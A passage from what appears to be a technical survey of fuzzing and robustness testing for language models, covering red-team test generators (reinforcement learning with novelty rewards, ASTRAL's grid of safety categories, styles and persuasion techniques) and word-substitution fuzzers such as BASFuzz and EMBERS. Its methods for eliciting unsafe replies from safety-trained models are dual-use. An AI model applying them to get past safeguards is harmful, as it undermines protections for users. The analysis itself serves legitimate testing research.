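Here r is the reward for test x, b is the average reward, and α sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ log π(x) is the direction in which to change θ to make x more likely. The update moves θ in that direction if the reward is above average and in the opposite direction if it is below. Computing the gradient requires access only to the generator, so the target can remain a black box. Hong and colleagues use a refinement called proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much one update can change the generator.

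Suppose a generator's only reward is R(y). It can write just three tests, has one adjustable number for each, and takes a step of size 1 averaged over all three.

| Test | Failure score | Probability at the start | After one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 20% | 23.5% |
| B | 0.8 | 20% | 23.1% |
| C | 0.1 | 60% | 53.4% |

The average score rises from 0.40 to 0.45, so the training is working. Both useful tests have become more common, but A has gained slightly more than B, and the gap keeps growing. A generator that wrote A and B equally often would average 0.85, while one that wrote only A would average 0.90, so the best possible generator under this reward repeats a single input forever. Giving A and B equal scores would not prevent this, because whichever was more common at the start would gain faster as C disappeared.

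A novelty term changes the result because it depends on what the generator has already written. If a repetition penalty of 0.3 lowers A's reward to 0.6, B becomes the better choice until repetition lowers its reward too. The entropy bonus doesn't depend on earlier outputs, so it can keep a generator switching between a few known successes without rewarding it for finding new ones.

Hong and colleagues offer this explanation of the collapse as a conjecture, but their experiments fit it. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, as the generator against several targets, using three random seeds for each method. In one task, the generator added a few words to the beginning of a film review and the target continued the text. The novelty terms made the tests much more varied, and about the same share drew toxic replies as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Against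 models trained to follow instructions, the generator with novelty rewards found tests that were both more varied and more often successful. Simpler remedies did worse. A higher β gave more variety but fewer successes, and sampling words more randomly helped, but less than the novelty rewards did.

The diversity measures were SelfBLEU (the same comparison with other tests that B₁ uses) and distance between sentence vectors, which is nearly what B₂ rewards. A generator trained on these measures should be expected to score well on them, so comparing it with rivals that were not trained on them is somewhat circular. The result is more convincing because rewarding only new wording also made the tests more varied in meaning.

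The failure score has a similar weakness, because a generator rewarded by a classifier will exploit the classifier's mistakes as readily as the target's. Against LLaMA2-7b-chat, which had been trained extensively to avoid toxic replies, the generator found 196 inputs whose replies the classifier scored as toxic. Hong and colleagues print four of these replies in the main text of their paper. One, which got a toxicity probability of 94%, says that a language model cannot become a doctor. Another denies that college football is a real activity. Both are odd but hardly toxic. A reply about the life of a Chinese cook could fairly be called demeaning, so some of the 196 successes may be real, but an unknown number are the classifier's mistakes.

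Tests of robustness to wording must also preserve the meaning of the seed, which Hong and colleagues' tests do not have to do because they are new requests or additions. If a fuzzer rewarded any change in a translation, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to change what the source sentence means. CARL, which Yao and colleagues published in 2024, uses policy gradients to attack models that process program code. According to Xiao and colleagues, its reward combines fluency, "alienation rate" and consistency between code and text, with the aim of changing the input as little as possible. They mention no reward for novelty. Repetition may matter less when every test starts from a different piece of code, but the generator could still end up making the same alteration everywhere.

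### Giving a language model a specification

With suitable instructions, an LLM can write tests without further training. Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, used GPT-3.5 this way to check whether other models refuse unsafe requests. They wanted to avoid the weaknesses of fixed safety datasets, which go out of date and cover some subjects far more fully than others. In one dataset, only one of 839 drug-related entries mentioned fentanyl.

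ASTRAL's specification is a grid with three dimensions:

| Dimension | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety category | 14 | animal abuse, financial crime, privacy violation |
| Writing style | 6 | slang, misspellings, technical terms |
| Persuasion technique | 5 | citing an expert, citing statistics, logical appeal |

The 14 categories, 6 styles and 5 techniques form 420 combinations. ASTRAL prompts the generator for three tests per combination, or 1,260 in all, which gives 90 tests per category, 210 per style and 252 per technique.

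ASTRAL uses GPT-3.5 to write its tests. A retrieval step first looks up relevant texts in a store and adds them to the model's instructions. Ugarte and colleagues filled the store with 280 texts, 20 for each category, that had already drawn unsafe replies from GPT-3.5, and checked them by hand. GPT-3.5 also gets three examples of the required style and three of the required persuasion technique. In the fullest version, it can search the web for recent news, so that the tests refer to current events. ASTRAL then sends each test to the target, and GPT-3.5 labels the reply safe, unsafe or unknown.

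The researchers tested seven models with three versions of ASTRAL and with a random sample of 1,260 texts from BeaverTails, a fixed dataset with the same 14 categories. On five of the models, at least two versions of ASTRAL found more than twice as many unsafe replies as the fixed texts did. The advantage was much smaller on the other two models, where the best version found 31% more for Vicuna and 22% more for Llama 3. One version found 56 unsafe replies from Llama 3, while the fixed texts found 59, a difference that could easily be chance.

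The added material caused more failures in some models but not others. Examples of style and persuasion raised failures from 267 to 368 for Mistral and from 216 to 271 for GPT-3.5, but lowered them slightly for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Vicuna. Web search raised failures from 21 to 54 for Llama 2 and made little difference for OpenAI's models. Llama 2 was 16 months old at the time, so its safety training may not have covered recent events.

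It is hard to tell how much of ASTRAL's advantage comes from the grid. All three versions used both the grid and the retrieval store, which contained only texts that had already worked on GPT-3.5. The BeaverTails sample was not filtered this way. A random sample of texts that had passed the same check would have been a fairer baseline, and might have scored closer to ASTRAL even without a generator.

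The grid guarantees that the generator receives a request for every combination. But ASTRAL has no step to confirm that the text is in the requested style, and three tests per cell are too few to show that a target is safe for that combination. If a target fails 30% of the time in a cell, all three tests will pass about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). Totals for a whole category or style are more reliable, and Ugarte and colleagues found that both strongly influenced how safely the models behaved. This is partly a result about robustness, since a safe model ought to refuse a request in slang if it refuses the same request in standard English. But the tests in different styles also differ in content, so the comparison is less controlled than with a metamorphic relation.

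### Can a weak generator test a strong target?

Xiao and colleagues argue that a learning-based fuzzer is limited by its neural network. If the target is much more powerful than the generator, they write, the generator often fails to produce effective tests, "resulting in conservative robustness assessments". They use "conservative" to mean that the fuzzer finds too few failures and makes the target look more robust than it is, although a conservative estimate usually errs on the side of caution. They cite no experiment for the claim.

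But writing a difficult question can be much easier than answering it. BERT can suggest a synonym for a word in a contract without being able to translate the contract. The search then uses the target's responses to find the harmful suggestions, which is some of the work a more capable generator might have done. BASFuzz, Xiao and colleagues' own tool, also relies on this. It takes replacement words from a multilingual dictionary network and ranks them with an embedding model, neither of which could perform the target's task.

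The BAE experiments provide some indirect evidence. The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers after each fuzzer had altered the reviews, so a lower figure means a more effective fuzzer. The LSTM is an older and smaller type of network than BERT. The BAE figures are for the version that only replaces words.

| Reviews | LSTM: TextFooler | LSTM: BAE | BERT: TextFooler | BERT: BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
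| Amazon | 31.0% | 21.0% | 30.0% | 36.0% |
| Yelp | 28.0% | 20.0% | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| IMDB | 20.0% | 22.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% |
| MR | 25.5% | 24.2% | 30.7% | 44.1% |

When the classifier under attack was BERT, TextFooler's fixed synonyms beat BAE's BERT-generated suggestions on all four sets, and on six of the seven that Garg and Ramakrishnan tested. Against the LSTM and another older network, BAE won 13 of 14 comparisons. If the generator's power decided the outcome, BERT should have beaten a fixed set of word vectors every time. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that BAE did worse against BERT because the generator and the classifier started from the same parameters, so words that BERT predicts as likely in a sentence may do little to disturb a classifier built on BERT. They did not test this explanation, for instance by running BAE with an unrelated masked language model.

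Other experiments pair a weak generator with a stronger target but never change the generator. Hong and colleagues used GPT-2 to find 196 failures in a LLaMA2 model with about fifty times as many parameters, although the doubtful toxicity scores make this less impressive. GPT-3.5 wrote all of ASTRAL's tests, including those for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On both models, at least two versions of ASTRAL found more than twice as many failures as the fixed dataset, though GPT-3.5 had the help of examples that were known to work. Neither result shows how many failures a stronger generator would have found.

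In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied both the generator and the target. They tested more than 600 pairs of models and found that success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the generator. This is good evidence for Xiao and colleagues' claim when an LLM writes safety tests, but it does not show whether the claim holds for small changes of wording, where the generator has a much simpler job. A comparable experiment on wording changes would keep the search, seeds and query limit fixed, vary only the network that proposes the words, and have people check whether the successful tests altered the meaning of the seeds.

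Until someone has done that, the claim seems plausible for generators that must invent a whole request and doubtful for those that suggest synonyms. In both cases, a low success rate may be due to a weak generator as much as to a robust target.

### Slow training, new targets and cheap further tests

Xiao and colleagues also say that learning-based fuzzers converge slowly and generalise poorly, again without citing an experiment. Convergence is the point at which further training brings little improvement, so slow convergence can affect only generators that need training. BAE and ASTRAL use ready-made networks, but they can still be slow for other reasons. Xiao and colleagues report that BAE and BERT-Attack needed more than 300 minutes per valid test on LLM-based software.

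Even when reinforcement learning converges slowly, its training produces useful tests. Hong and colleagues count every test that the generator writes during training, including the early ones, so a tester can stop training once it has found enough failures. The novelty terms also make convergence an odd goal, since a generator that had fully converged would have stopped finding anything new.

Poor transfer is a more serious concern for a generator trained this way. It learns from one target's replies and may become specialized in that target's faults. The developer then repairs those faults, and the next version has different ones. This affects a prompted generator less because its instructions can stay the same. ASTRAL's stored examples all came from failures of GPT-3.5, yet the resulting tests also worked on the other six models. Two later studies applied ASTRAL to newer models. *Early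 External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) tested o3-mini before its release, and *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared the two models.

The argument for training a generator is that it only has to be done once, whereas BAE runs a new search for every seed. For a 20-word sentence, BAE makes 20 queries to rank the words and then up to 50 for each position, so a failed attempt can take about 1,000. A trained generator writes a complete test in one go, and trying it on the target takes one query. As an invented example, suppose that training takes 40,000 queries, that one in ten of the generator's tests then succeeds, and that a search takes 200 queries per success. The generator uses 190 fewer queries per success, so it makes up for its training after about 210 successes. With a lower success rate or a target that changes every month, it might never do so.

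The saving also depends on the later tests differing from one another. Novelty rewards influence the generator only during training. After that the generator no longer changes, and its second thousand tests may closely resemble the first. Hong and colleagues measured variety over the whole training run, so their results don't show how varied a finished generator's output would be.

Another way to produce tests with little computation is to have an LLM write the rules. Xiao and colleagues describe a tool for mobile apps that Zhe Liu and colleagues published in 2024. Its LLM first writes text that an app's input pages will accept, then writes mutation rules that become the basis of further fuzzing generators. An ordinary program can apply such rules thousands of times without calling the LLM again, but the rules will have the same limits as any other fixed set.

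## Mutation-based fuzzers: how a seed text is altered

The alterations that a mutation-based fuzzer can make are called its mutation operators, and they limit what it can find. A fuzzer that only swaps synonyms will never reveal that a translator fails on typing errors, however good its search is.

### From characters to sentences

The smallest operators swap or replace single characters. In 2018 Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk showed that random edits like these could break neural translation systems. HotFlip, also from 2018, found the most damaging character change by using the target's gradients, which a black-box tester cannot access. *It's Morphin' Time!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) describes both as background and introduces MORPHEUS, a tool that changes inflections, the forms of a word that mark tense, number and so on. English is a second language for about two thirds of its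 speakers, who often get inflections wrong, so software ought to cope with such mistakes.

MORPHEUS works through the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a sentence. It reduces each one to its dictionary form, lists the other forms and keeps whichever makes the target's output worst. The part of speech has to stay the same, so the noun "duck" can become "ducks" but not "ducking". A word usually has fewer than five possible forms, which keeps the number of queries low.

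In one test, MORPHEUS changed a question to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" The target model had answered "2018" to the original question but gave no answer to the altered one. In another test, changing two words in a report of an air strike made a translation model produce a French sentence about Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Congo. Over 3,003 English sentences, MORPHEUS cut the translation model's BLEU score from 43.2 to 20.6, on a scale of 0 to 100. Choosing inflections at random cut it to 30.4, so more than half of the drop required no feedback from the target.

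Tan and colleagues also had people rate samples of the texts that had severely degraded the target's performance. The raters thought a human could have written about 95% of them. A separate group of native US English speakers was stricter, rejecting 14% of the questions and 9% of the news sentences. MORPHEUS picks the word forms that most reduce the target's performance, which are not necessarily the mistakes that learners make.

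Other operators replace a whole word with a synonym or with a broader or narrower term. "Vehicle" might become "transport", which is broader, or "car", which is narrower. Synonyms are safer because they change the meaning less. If "the vehicle hit a tree" becomes "the car hit a tree", a correct translation will also become more specific.

The largest mutations rewrite the whole sentence. In 2018, Mohit Iyyer and colleagues used a network that paraphrases a sentence to fit a chosen syntactic pattern. A paraphrase can change word order and vocabulary together, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a failure.

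Some operators change the meaning on purpose. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) describes two tools that use BERT to test translators. SIT replaces one word and checks that the translation keeps its structure. PatInv makes a sentence with similar syntax but a different meaning, so the translator fails the test if its output stays the same.

*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) cites evidence that LLMs are still often sensitive to small alterations, from typing errors to paraphrases. Testers can also combine operators, but ten operators already make 45 pairs. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (2025) used search algorithms to choose which combinations to run, and found that some alterations were consistently the most confusing across the LLMs and tasks it tested.

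### Finding and ranking replacement words

Xiao and colleagues' tool, BASFuzz, replaces single words. Its input might be the instruction "Please translate the following German sentence into English:" followed by an invented contract clause, "Der Mieter kann den Vertrag bei schweren Mängeln schriftlich kündigen" (the tenant may terminate the contract in writing if there are serious defects).

1. BASFuzz joins the instruction and the clause, then sets aside the stop words, which are very common words that carry little meaning of their own. Here they are "the", "into", "der", "kann", "den" and "bei". Twelve of the 18 words are left.
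2. It looks up each of the twelve in the Open Multilingual Wordnet, a network that links words by meaning across dozens of languages. It collects synonyms, near-synonyms, and the terms directly above and below the word in the hierarchy.
3. An embedding model, built on the LLM Gemma 2, turns the original word and each candidate into vectors v and w. BASFuzz calculates their cosine similarity, v·w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖).
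4. It keeps the ten most similar candidates.

For "Vertrag" (contract), the result might look like this, with invented similarities:

| Candidate | Relation to "Vertrag" | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Kontrakt (contract) | synonym | 0.93 |
| Vereinbarung (agreement) | broader | 0.84 |
| Mietvertrag (tenancy agreement) | narrower | 0.82 |
| Abkommen (accord) | near-synonym | 0.74 |
| Versprechen (promise) | near-synonym | 0.45 |

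BASFuzz has a limit of ten and sets no minimum similarity, so it would keep all five, including "Abkommen" and "Versprechen", which it would drop with a limit of three. A word with few good synonyms can therefore end up with some poor ones.

Another weakness of the ranking is that the embedding model encodes each word without its sentence, although Xiao and colleagues say the model helps with words that have several meanings. "Mangel", the singular of "Mängeln", can mean a defect or a shortage, so a replacement meaning "shortage" could rank high even though the clause is about defects.

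Each of the twelve words can stay as it is or take one of ten replacements, so the perturbation space has 11¹² texts, about 3 trillion. That is far too many to test, so BASFuzz ranks the words by their effect on the output and uses the ranking to guide its search.

If six stop words would each have had ten candidates, leaving them out shrinks the space by a factor of 11⁶, or about 1.8 million. Xiao and colleagues give a different formula. For a text of n words, of which a share ρ are stop words, the space shrinks to (1 − ρ)ⁿ of its original size, which here would be a factor of only about 1,500. Their formula can't be right in general, because it ignores the number of candidates per word. The real factor is probably well below 1.8 million, though, since a dictionary network offers few synonyms for "the". The filter also stops BASFuzz from testing articles and many prepositions, which language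 learners often get wrong.

### Four sources of words compared

Xiao and colleagues tested how much the source of the words matters by running BASFuzz with four sources against Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. One source was GloVe, a fixed set of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. Another was WordNet, the English network that the multilingual one builds on. The table averages the results for translation into English from Czech, German and Russian.

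| Source of replacement words | Success rate | Words changed | Seconds per success | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, synonyms | 64.1% | 4.7% | 269 | 247 |
| WordNet, synonyms | 58.7% | 8.0% | 469 | 344 |
| Multilingual network, related words | 64.6% | 5.4% | 450 | 302 |
| Multilingual network, ranked by LLM embeddings | 69.1% | 3.8% | 396 | 208 |

The full version of BASFuzz, in the bottom row, had the highest success rate and changed the fewest words in all three languages. GloVe was the fastest in all three, because looking up stored vectors takes less time than running an embedding model. But GloVe needed 39 more queries per success on average. (The paper gives the average as 60.8, which is the figure for Czech alone.) If the target is slow or charges by the query, the full version could easily take less time or cost less.

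Adding the embedding model to the multilingual network raised the success rate by 4.5 percentage points and cut queries by almost a third. For German, the success rate rose by only 2.0 points. So the ranking seems to help, though perhaps not equally in every language, and the experiment covers only one target.

The gap between WordNet and the multilingual network is harder to interpret. The WordNet version used only synonyms, while the other also used broader and narrower terms, so either the larger network or the wider choice of relations could explain the gain. WordNet also covers only English, and Xiao and colleagues do not explain how the WordNet version replaced Czech, German or Russian words. If it could alter only the English instruction, its low success rate is weak evidence about the quality of its synonyms.

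### Altering the instruction and the text together

Many earlier fuzzers altered either the instruction or the text it applies to. BASFuzz treats them as one input and can alter both. In the tenancy example, each part has six alterable words with 11 options per word, which gives 11⁶ variants, or about 1.8 million. Altering one part at a time gives about 3.5 million inputs. Altering both together gives nearly 900,000 times as many, including any that fail only when a particular change to the instruction is combined with a particular change to the text.

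Two changes might together cause a failure that neither would cause alone. Xiao and colleagues mention "interpret" as one replacement for "translate". An LLM asked to interpret a plain German sentence into English will probably translate it. But if the fuzzer has also put an obscure legal term into the sentence, the LLM might explain the sentence instead of translating it.

If a fuzzer alters only the instruction, and the instruction still asks for an English translation, the reference translation still matches the German text, so a bad output is more clearly the target's fault. If the fuzzer changes the German, the reference may no longer fit. Some changes to the instruction also make the reference unsuitable. For example, if the fuzzer replaced "English" with the narrower term "Old English", an LLM that followed the instruction faithfully would get a very low BLEU score.

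What a mutation tests also depends on who writes the instruction. In a translation app, the developer usually writes it once and users supply only the text. Altering the text then simulates different users, while altering the instruction tests whether the developer chose robust wording. In a general chatbot, the user writes both, so altering either one simulates different users.

Xiao and colleagues argue that altering only the instruction or only the text misses faults and can lead to false conclusions, but their experiments do not isolate the effect of altering both. None of their ablations alters only one, and their comparisons with other fuzzers also change the search method or the source of words. A direct test would run BASFuzz three times on the same seeds with the same query limit, altering only the instruction, then only the text, then both.

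### EMBERS: operators based on observed failures

Mutations that change inflections or synonyms are based on general features of language rather than on known weaknesses of a particular target. In *EMBERS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead studied how one type of software fails, then designed operators to provoke those failures. Their targets are deep research systems, in which an LLM breaks a difficult question into subquestions, searches the web repeatedly and combines what it finds into an answer.

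They collected 1,932 complete records of such research from three systems, DeepDiver, WebSailor and WebExplorer, and randomly sampled 384 that ended in a wrong answer. For each, they looked for the earliest mistake the system never corrected. Two of the researchers studied the same 100 records to agree on categories, then divided the rest between them.

In 252 of the 384 records (65.6%), the system made its first mistake while interpreting the question and forming subquestions. In another 93 (24.2%), the first mistake came during the web search, and in 39 (10.2%), during the final reasoning. In one case the system had to add the years of John Lennon's birth and death, but added up their digits instead. Li and colleagues did not correct the mistakes and rerun the systems, so they can't be sure that each mistake caused the wrong answer.

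They sorted the mistakes into nine categories and derived nine mutation rules from eight of them:

| What went wrong | Share of failures | Mutation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Misread ambiguous wording | 18.8% | rephrase a date, reference or relationship in a potentially misleading way |
| Dropped a necessary detail | 18.5% | make a qualifying detail less explicit |
| Overlooked an essential clue | 17.4% | add true but irrelevant background |
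| Could not identify something from an indirect description | 10.9% | replace a name with an indirect description |
| Followed a popular related topic | 4.7% | add such a topic to the search query |
| Used distracting or colloquial search terms | 5.7% | add irrelevant words, or make the query colloquial (two rules) |
| Mistranslated a name or phrase | 2.6% | use alternative translations or mix languages |
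| Could not read a web page | 11.2% | none |
| Failed at simple counting, ordering or arithmetic | 10.2% | add a simple step of this kind |

Unreadable web pages have no rule because altering the wording of a question can't reproduce them.

#### Keeping the right answer

EMBERS takes its seeds from existing sets of questions with known answers. It keeps only the questions that the target answers correctly three times in a row. For each test, it alters either the original question or one of the intermediate searches, with equal probability, using a suitable rule picked at random.

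An LLM, DeepSeek-V3.2, applies the rule in four steps. Suppose the rule is to replace a lake's name with an indirect description. The LLM first separates what may change (the name) from what must stay (the information requested about the lake). It then chooses a description, searches the web to check that the description is true and fits the intended lake, and writes and inspects the new question.

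If EMBERS has altered the question, the target starts again from the beginning. If it has altered a search, the target keeps all its earlier work and continues from the new query. For example, "Peacemaker TV series filming location" might become "Where did they shoot the Peacemaker show?" Neither change should affect the correct final answer, so EMBERS counts a failure when DeepSeek-V3.2 judges that the target's new answer no longer matches it.

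An altered input that the target still answers correctly can become a seed for further alterations. EMBERS keeps such an input if the target took more steps on it than on any earlier input that came from the same original question and was last altered by the same rule. In the failure study, wrong answers took 19.9 steps on average and right ones 15.2, so a longer run might mean the target is closer to failing. To limit drift from the original question, EMBERS favours seeds that it has altered or selected fewer times.

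#### What the tests found

Li and colleagues tested WebSailor and WebExplorer, each with one LLM of 32 billion parameters and one of 8 billion. With four sets of questions, this made 16 settings, and EMBERS ran for 24 hours in each. They left out DeepDiver because they had its records but could not run it. Of 4,109 candidate questions, only 271 to 775 qualified as seeds for each combination of software and LLM, because it had to answer a question correctly three times.

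EMBERS reported 8,340 failures, 3.21 times as many as DR-Arena, the better of two rival methods. But it also ran 3.11 times as many tests, so the two methods had nearly the same failure rate. EMBERS found more failures almost entirely because it was faster. It may be faster partly because many of its tests continue from the middle of an earlier run.

The count is also unfair to EMBERS because many of DR-Arena's apparent failures were answers, right or wrong, to a different question. DR-Arena writes new research tasks, and human evaluators found that only 28% of a sample of its tests preserved the original request, compared with 93% for EMBERS. RobustAlpacaEval, which paraphrases the question and preserved the request 99% of the time, is a fairer comparison. EMBERS found 7.87 times as many failures as RobustAlpacaEval with 4.45 times as many tests, so each EMBERS test was about 1.8 times as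 likely to produce a reported failure.

Failure rates differed widely between rules. Making a detail less explicit led to failure in 66% of tests and replacing a name with a description in 55%, while adding irrelevant words to a search did so in only 21%. The 66% probably includes many false alarms. When Li and colleagues examined the faulty tests in a sample, the most common problem (63%) was that EMBERS had removed information needed to identify the answer. For example, one test replaced the year and the scores in a question about the Eurovision Song Contest with vague descriptions, so there was no way to tell which countries the question meant.

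The 21% is uncertain for a different reason. A target that answers a question correctly 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing three times in a row, so the seeds may include quite a few such questions. These would fail a fifth of the time if rerun unaltered. Li and colleagues ran each altered test only once to save time, and acknowledge that chance may have affected the counts. Rerunning each unaltered seed once would give a baseline failure rate.

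EMBERS was also tested with parts removed to see what each contributed. Without web searches during mutation, it ran 33% fewer tests and found 28% fewer failures, so the proportion of tests that failed rose slightly, from 37% to 40%. The searches seem to help EMBERS produce more tests. They may also make the tests more accurate, but the failure counts don't measure accuracy.

Failures fell by 20% when the equal split between questions and searches was removed and rules were picked at random from all nine. This result is more puzzling because five of the nine rules alter the question, so the share of altered questions should rise only from 50% to about 56%, and the two most productive rules should become slightly more common. Some other difference between the two versions, or chance, may have caused the drop.

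Li and colleagues then used the records from these tests to train the larger LLM further. The share of unaltered questions that it answered correctly three times in a row rose from 48.5% to 54.5% on one set and from 60.4% to 69.6% on another. They did not check whether it also handled altered questions better. Training a second copy on records from unaltered questions would show whether the mutations contributed anything beyond the effect of extra training.

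## Mutation-based fuzzers: how the search chooses the next alteration

With ten possible replacements for each word, a one-sentence contract clause can have trillions of variants, but a fuzzer can usually make only a few hundred queries. Its search method determines which words it alters first, which altered texts it develops further and when it stops searching.

Much of the research comes from the group that built BASFuzz. In *LEAP* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), the group used a particle swarm. It later used beam search in ABS, a fuzzer introduced in *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), and best-first search in *ABFS* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). BASFuzz combines beam search with simulated annealing.

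### Ranking the words

ABS, ABFS and BASFuzz rank the words much as BAE does, by masking or deleting one at a time and measuring how much worse the output becomes. BASFuzz replaces each word in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and compares BLEU scores. The table illustrates this with invented scores for four words of the tenancy clause and its instruction. The unaltered input scores 0.50.

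| Masked word | BLEU | Fall (d) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| kündigen (terminate) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.089 |
| Mieter (tenant) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.038 |
| schriftlich (in writing) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| Please | 0.52 | −0.02 | −0.004 |

The last column uses the formula that Xiao and colleagues give:

importance = softmax(d) × d

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, by dividing each e^d by the sum of them all. Here d is the fall in BLEU for a word, and weighting it by softmax gives a score proportional to d × e^d. This doesn't affect the search, because BASFuzz uses only the order of the words. BLEU scores lie between 0 and 1, so d is never below −1, and from there up d × e^d always increases with d. Ranking the words by d alone would therefore give the same order.

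For classification, the score is the target's confidence in the original label. ABS is a black-box fuzzer and cannot read an LLM's internal probabilities, so one of its instructions tells the LLM to reply with a label and a confidence score to three decimal places. The search therefore relies on the LLM's stated confidence, which may not match the probability it assigns to the label internally.

Ranking the words takes one query per word. ABS and BASFuzz rank them once, at the start. ABFS ranks them again for every altered text that it develops further. This takes 40 queries each time for a 40-word input, but the ranking then reflects the changes already made. ABFS also adjusts each word's score using the average of its recent scores. If deleting a word changes the label, ABFS adds the rise in confidence for the new label to the fall for the old one, so a deletion that takes "positive" from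 0.9 to 0.3 and "negative" from 0.1 to 0.7 scores 1.2.

The ranking is only a rough guide, because masking a word is a different change from replacing it with a synonym. A translator is bound to produce a poor translation when "kündigen" is masked, but it may handle a synonym well.

### Greedy search

BAE uses a greedy search, which chooses the best replacement for each word before moving to the next. TextFooler (Jin et al., 2020) works the same way. PWWS (Ren et al., 2019) orders the words by both their importance and how much replacing them changes the classification probability.

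For 20 words with ten replacements each, a greedy search needs at most about 220 queries, including the ranking, but it never revises an earlier choice. Suppose one replacement for the first word lowers the target's confidence to 0.80 and another lowers it only to 0.85. The search keeps the 0.80 replacement, after which no change to the second word takes the confidence below 0.75. The 0.85 replacement, combined with the right change to the second word, would have lowered it to 0.45. The search is stuck at a local optimum, a position that no single further step can improve enough.

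Xiao and colleagues report that TextFooler's success rate fell from 88.5% against BERT to 38.4% against Llama 2 70B on news articles, and from 87.5% to 49.0% on film reviews. They conclude that fuzzers built for small networks work poorly on LLMs. The size of the fall looks less certain after their later experiments with BASFuzz, in which TextFooler scored 59.5% and 62.4% on the same two kinds of text against Llama 3 70B, a newer model of equal size.

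### Particle swarms

Particle swarm optimisation, which Kennedy and Eberhart devised in 1995, imitates a flock of birds looking for food. Many candidate solutions, called particles, move through the space of possibilities and are drawn towards the best places found so far. In LEAP, each particle is a version of the seed text:

1. For every word, LEAP finds the synonym that does most to mislead the classifier. Each of 60 particles starts as a copy of the text with one such replacement. LEAP picks the replacements at random, with the more effective ones more likely.
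2. LEAP records the best version that each particle has reached and the best in the whole swarm.
3. In each round, a particle may take over words from its own best version and then from the swarm's best. Its velocity, a set of numbers with one for each word, affects how likely each word is to change.
4. LEAP may then try replacing a particle's words one at a time and keep the best replacement. The probability of this step is 1 minus the share of words already changed, so a version with 10% of its words changed has a 90% chance.
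5. The search ends when the label changes, or after 20 rounds.

Copying words from one particle to another can combine two useful changes that different particles found separately. The starting velocities come partly from a Lévy flight, a random walk with many short steps and occasional long jumps, which is meant to spread the particles more widely.

Xiao and colleagues used LEAP to attack BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and an LSTM on film reviews, news articles and lines of poetry. LEAP's success rate averaged 79.1%, compared with 73.0% for an earlier particle swarm method. Its lead ranged from 0.8 percentage points for DistilBERT on film reviews to 20.4 for the LSTM on news.

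LEAP changed about 14% of the words on average, sometimes with odd results. In a news item about the possible sale of a financial website, it changed "commentary Web site" to "commentary vane site" and "Business Week" to "job Week". BERT then changed the item's label from science and technology to business, which is arguably the better label for the sale of a company.

All three targets are now old, and LEAP's method takes many queries and a lot of time with an LLM. The news articles average 43 words, so step 4 could take more than 2,000 queries a round for the whole swarm, even with one replacement per word. In preliminary trials on LLMs, swarm and genetic searches took more than 500 minutes per success, and Xiao and colleagues left them out of the BASFuzz comparison.

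### Beam search and best-first search

Beam search keeps several altered texts at once. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (2021) describes the basic procedure. In each round, the fuzzer takes one content word, replaces it with each of its synonyms in turn and keeps the K best results for the next round. K is the beam width, and a greedy search is a beam search of width one. In the example above, a beam width of two would have kept both replacements for the first word and found the combination that scores 0.45.

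*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compared beam widths of one, four and eight, using the same synonyms for each. In one test, increasing the width from one to eight reduced the share of words changed from 3.41% to 3.20% with synonyms from GloVe, and from 4.76% to 4.46% with synonyms from WordNet. The source of the synonyms affected this share much more than the width did.

ABS varies the width from round to round:

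width = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × share of texts in the beam that improved on their predecessors

If the limits were two and six, for example, the width would be five when three out of four texts had improved and two when none had. Xiao and colleagues argue that a fuzzer should explore more widely while its changes are working and concentrate on fewer texts when they are not. One could equally argue the opposite, since a search with no improving texts may be stuck and need more variety. To avoid getting stuck, ABS also replaces the worst text in the new beam with the best text found so far, if that text is better.

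ABFS uses best-first search, keeping promising texts in a queue ordered by the target's confidence in the original label. It always alters the text with the lowest confidence next. If this brings no progress, it returns to the next text in the queue, which may come from a much earlier stage. In one of the paper's examples, a greedy search gets stuck at a confidence of 0.714, while best-first search reaches 0.497 by a different route.

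Xiao and colleagues report an average success rate of 86.1% for ABS on three classification datasets, about 18 percentage points above PWWS, the best of the older methods they tested. In the later BASFuzz experiments on the same datasets, ABS averaged 73.3%, only 7 points above PWWS, and ABFS averaged 71.2%. The choice of target models may explain the change, but the smaller lead suggests that a search method's advantage does not carry over reliably between experiments.

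### The BASFuzz loop

Simulated annealing takes its name from the slow cooling of metal. A search of this kind sometimes accepts a change for the worse, in the hope of escaping from a local optimum. It does so often at first, when a setting called the temperature is high, and less often as the temperature falls. BASFuzz adds this to a beam search:

1. BASFuzz ranks the words. The beam contains only the unaltered input, and the temperature is 1.
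2. It takes the next word in the ranking and replaces it, in every text in the beam, with each of its ten candidates.
3. It sends the new texts to the target and calculates the BLEU scores of the translations.
4. The annealing rule accepts or rejects each new text. If an accepted text has a BLEU score below 0.2, the search ends in success.
5. BASFuzz sets the next beam width from the spread of the scores, which it measures by entropy.
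6. With a probability of at least 90%, it gives one place in the next beam to the best text found so far.
7. It fills the other places by a random draw that favours texts with lower BLEU scores, then goes back to step 2 with the next word and a lower temperature.

If BASFuzz runs out of words to try, it returns the best text it has found. Xiao and colleagues explain the purpose of each part clearly, but several of the printed formulas don't work as described if BLEU scores range from 0 to 1, as the threshold of 0.2 implies.

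#### The annealing rule

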